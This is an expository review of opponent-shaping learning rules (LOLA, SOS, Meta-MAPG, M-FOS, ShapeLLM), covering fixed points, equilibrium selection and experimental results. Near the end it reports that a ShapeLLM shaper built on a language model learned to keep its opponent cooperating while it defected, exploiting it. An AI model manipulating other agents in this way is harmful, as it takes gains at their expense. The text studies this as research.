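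Soft second-order LOLA made both players better off in the humility game, so it may still be useful. Letcher left for future work the question of where it converges. A guarantee of joint improvement would have to cover the whole path or the final point, because a direction that helps both players at the equilibrium may not lead to an outcome that helps both.

### The case for staying

If a rule doesn't preserve fixed points, nothing prevents an outcome like the one in the tandem game. In symmetric games, the sign of k determines whether leaving a fixed point helps or harms the players, but LOLA leaves in both cases. Players who know all the derivatives could in principle check the sign first, though neither LOLA nor SOS does. SOS stays at the fixed point in both cases, so it avoids the harm but also misses the gain.

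A further objection is that LOLA's resting point depends on α. A fixed point is a property of the game, whereas α is a setting that someone chose for training. In the matching-pennies variant, changing α moves the outcome a long way:

| α | x at rest | y at rest | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | −0.077 | 0.115 | −0.124 | −0.068 |
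| 0.3 | −0.088 | 0.353 | −0.384 | −0.057 |
| 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.541 | −0.514 | 0.023 |

Player 2 does best at an α of about 0.17 and player 1 at about 0.64, so they would disagree about which α to use. When α is above 1/2, player 2 does worse than at the origin. As α goes to zero, the resting point approaches the origin and the gain disappears, so the size of the gain depends on α as well as on the game. Such a point is hard to defend as a solution, even when both players prefer it to the origin.

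Letcher and colleagues also defend stable fixed points by analogy with minimising a single loss, where a fixed point whose H is not positive semi-definite is a strict saddle, which gradient descent almost always avoids. They conclude that a looser stability condition would not generalise the minima that gradient descent can find. This is a good argument about which points gradient methods can reach, but it has little bearing on which outcomes the players should want.

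### Choosing an equilibrium before settling

Players could instead shape each other until they are close to a good equilibrium, then stop. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for players who maximise rewards. Their baseline is policy gradient, the reward-maximising version of naive learning. A designer chooses which equilibria count as good, for instance those with the highest payoffs. The paper analyses the probability that, after a given number of steps, the players are inside a region from which policy gradient is known to converge to one of these equilibria.

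The players use Meta-MAPG, a rule by Kim and colleagues that differentiates through several future learning steps. It adds two corrections to the policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for a player's effect on its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction for the player's effect on the others' updates. Shcherbinin and colleagues argue that only the peer-learning correction can be non-zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it has the same role as χ in LOLA.

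Their theory concerns equilibria that they call "SOS", short for second-order stationary, which has nothing to do with stable opponent shaping. If v is the joint policy gradient and φ* the equilibrium, the condition is that

⟨v(φ), φ − φ*⟩ ≤ −μ‖φ − φ*‖²

for some μ > 0 and all φ within some distance of φ*. Policy gradient must therefore pull the players towards φ* at a rate of at least μ. This is stricter than the definition of a stable fixed point, and it excludes the origin in matching pennies, where the pull is exactly zero.

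Suppose the players add λ times a correction M to v. Let μ_M be the rate at which M itself pulls towards φ* (formally, minus the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of M's derivative there). If μ_M is positive and λ is small, the paper's Proposition 2 gives three results:

- The resting point moves away from φ* by an amount proportional to λ.
- Near the new resting point, the players approach it at a rate of at least (μ + λμ_M)/2.
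- The ball in which the proof guarantees this approach has a larger radius than the corresponding ball for policy gradient.

The third result does not establish that shaping makes players more likely to reach the target region, as the paper infers, even if starting points are more likely to fall in the larger ball. The balls are only the regions where the proof works, and policy gradient may succeed from many points outside its ball. The larger ball also has a different centre, so it need not contain the smaller one.

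The condition on μ_M also does not measure losses. In the example above with L₁ = x² − xy − y, LOLA's shaping term points away from the equilibrium and gets stronger as the players move further from it. So μ_M is negative, even though both players gain from shaping.

Since a permanent correction moves the resting point, Shcherbinin and colleagues propose to "shape, then cool": the players use the full correction at first and later reduce λ to zero. Proposition 3 states that they converge to φ* with probability one if they are in the right region when the reduction begins and stay there. Letcher had rejected fixed schedules for p as arbitrary, but the switch to cooling can also depend on something observable, such as how often the players cooperate. Such a switch would favor some equilibria over others, because players could keep shaping for as long as they were defecting, which the proximity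 criterion in SOS doesn't allow.

The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. In a stag hunt where each player has a single probability of hunting the stag, the researchers tried a grid of 441 starting points. Policy gradient led to joint stag hunting from 27.0% of them and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. There were 72 starting points where only Meta-MAPG usually succeeded, and none where only policy gradient did. To see which correction mattered, they removed each in turn, with 100 runs per rule:

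| Rule | Stag hunt: runs ending in cooperation | Iterated prisoner's dilemma: runs ending in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The gain thus comes from influencing the other player, not from taking larger steps. When the researchers raised policy gradient's learning rate to match the average length of Meta-MAPG's early steps, policy gradient still succeeded from only 27.2% of starting points. Stronger shaping raised success to 62.8% at λ = 5.

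Cooling made no measurable difference. In a longer stag hunt experiment, 42.5% of pairs cooperated with it and 41.25% without it. This is probably because both equilibria are corners where the probabilities are 0 or 1. The shaping term fades there, as it does near tit-for-tat, so a permanent correction does little harm. A game like tandem would have been a harder test. The study did not include LOLA or stable opponent shaping, so it does not show whether a schedule works better than choosing p from the players' position.

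With neural networks the results were weak. In a cooking game that requires two players to coordinate, the median return was zero for every rule. Using the peer-learning correction by itself gave the highest mean return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the baseline, but almost all of that mean came from a single run with a return of 117. None of the 25 runs that switched shaping off at a fixed time learned the task. In a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every rule the researchers tried ended in mutual defection.

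### Learning to shape from experience

Some later methods drop the LOLA update and learn to influence an opponent by trial and error. M-FOS treats each episode of the opponent's training as one move in a larger game and maximizes its total reward over many episodes. SHAPER, a successor, does this with a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

These methods suggest a different idea of equilibrium. Levi and colleagues describe the "active equilibrium" of Kim and colleagues, in which no player could raise its long-term average reward by changing its learning rule. The players don't have to settle at a fixed point of the original game. In the matching-pennies variant with α = 0.1, for instance, two LOLA players would meet this condition if their only alternative were LookAhead.

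*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts the approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model play repeated games of 20 rounds. One copy is a naive learner that updates after every game. The other, the shaper, sees the previous round and a running count of past outcomes. It updates only after five games, to maximise its total reward over all of them. The shaper needs no derivatives of the opponent's loss.

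In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper kept its opponent cooperating while it defected more and more itself, so it did not bring about mutual cooperation. It received 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, whereas two naive learners defected and received 1 each. In chicken, the shaper received 2.98 and its opponent 1.01, compared with an average of 2.00 each for two naive learners.

Cooperation did emerge where it was the shaper's best outcome. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners ended with both hunting hares, for an average reward of 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted the stag and received about 3.96. When the researchers changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper's highest payoff came from mutual cooperation, the pair cooperated in every run, and the naive learner received 2.86 instead of 1. In these experiments, whether players cooperated depended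 on the shaper's payoffs, which no rule about fixed points would change.

Levi and colleagues cite work by Fung and colleagues (2023) on the sample complexity of M-FOS, meaning how much experience it needs to learn. Sample complexity is a separate question from whether several shapers learning together will converge. The main text of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* contains no convergence theorem, and its experiments pair a shaper with a naive learner. The paper therefore leaves open what happens when two shapers meet, the situation in which LOLA players overshoot.
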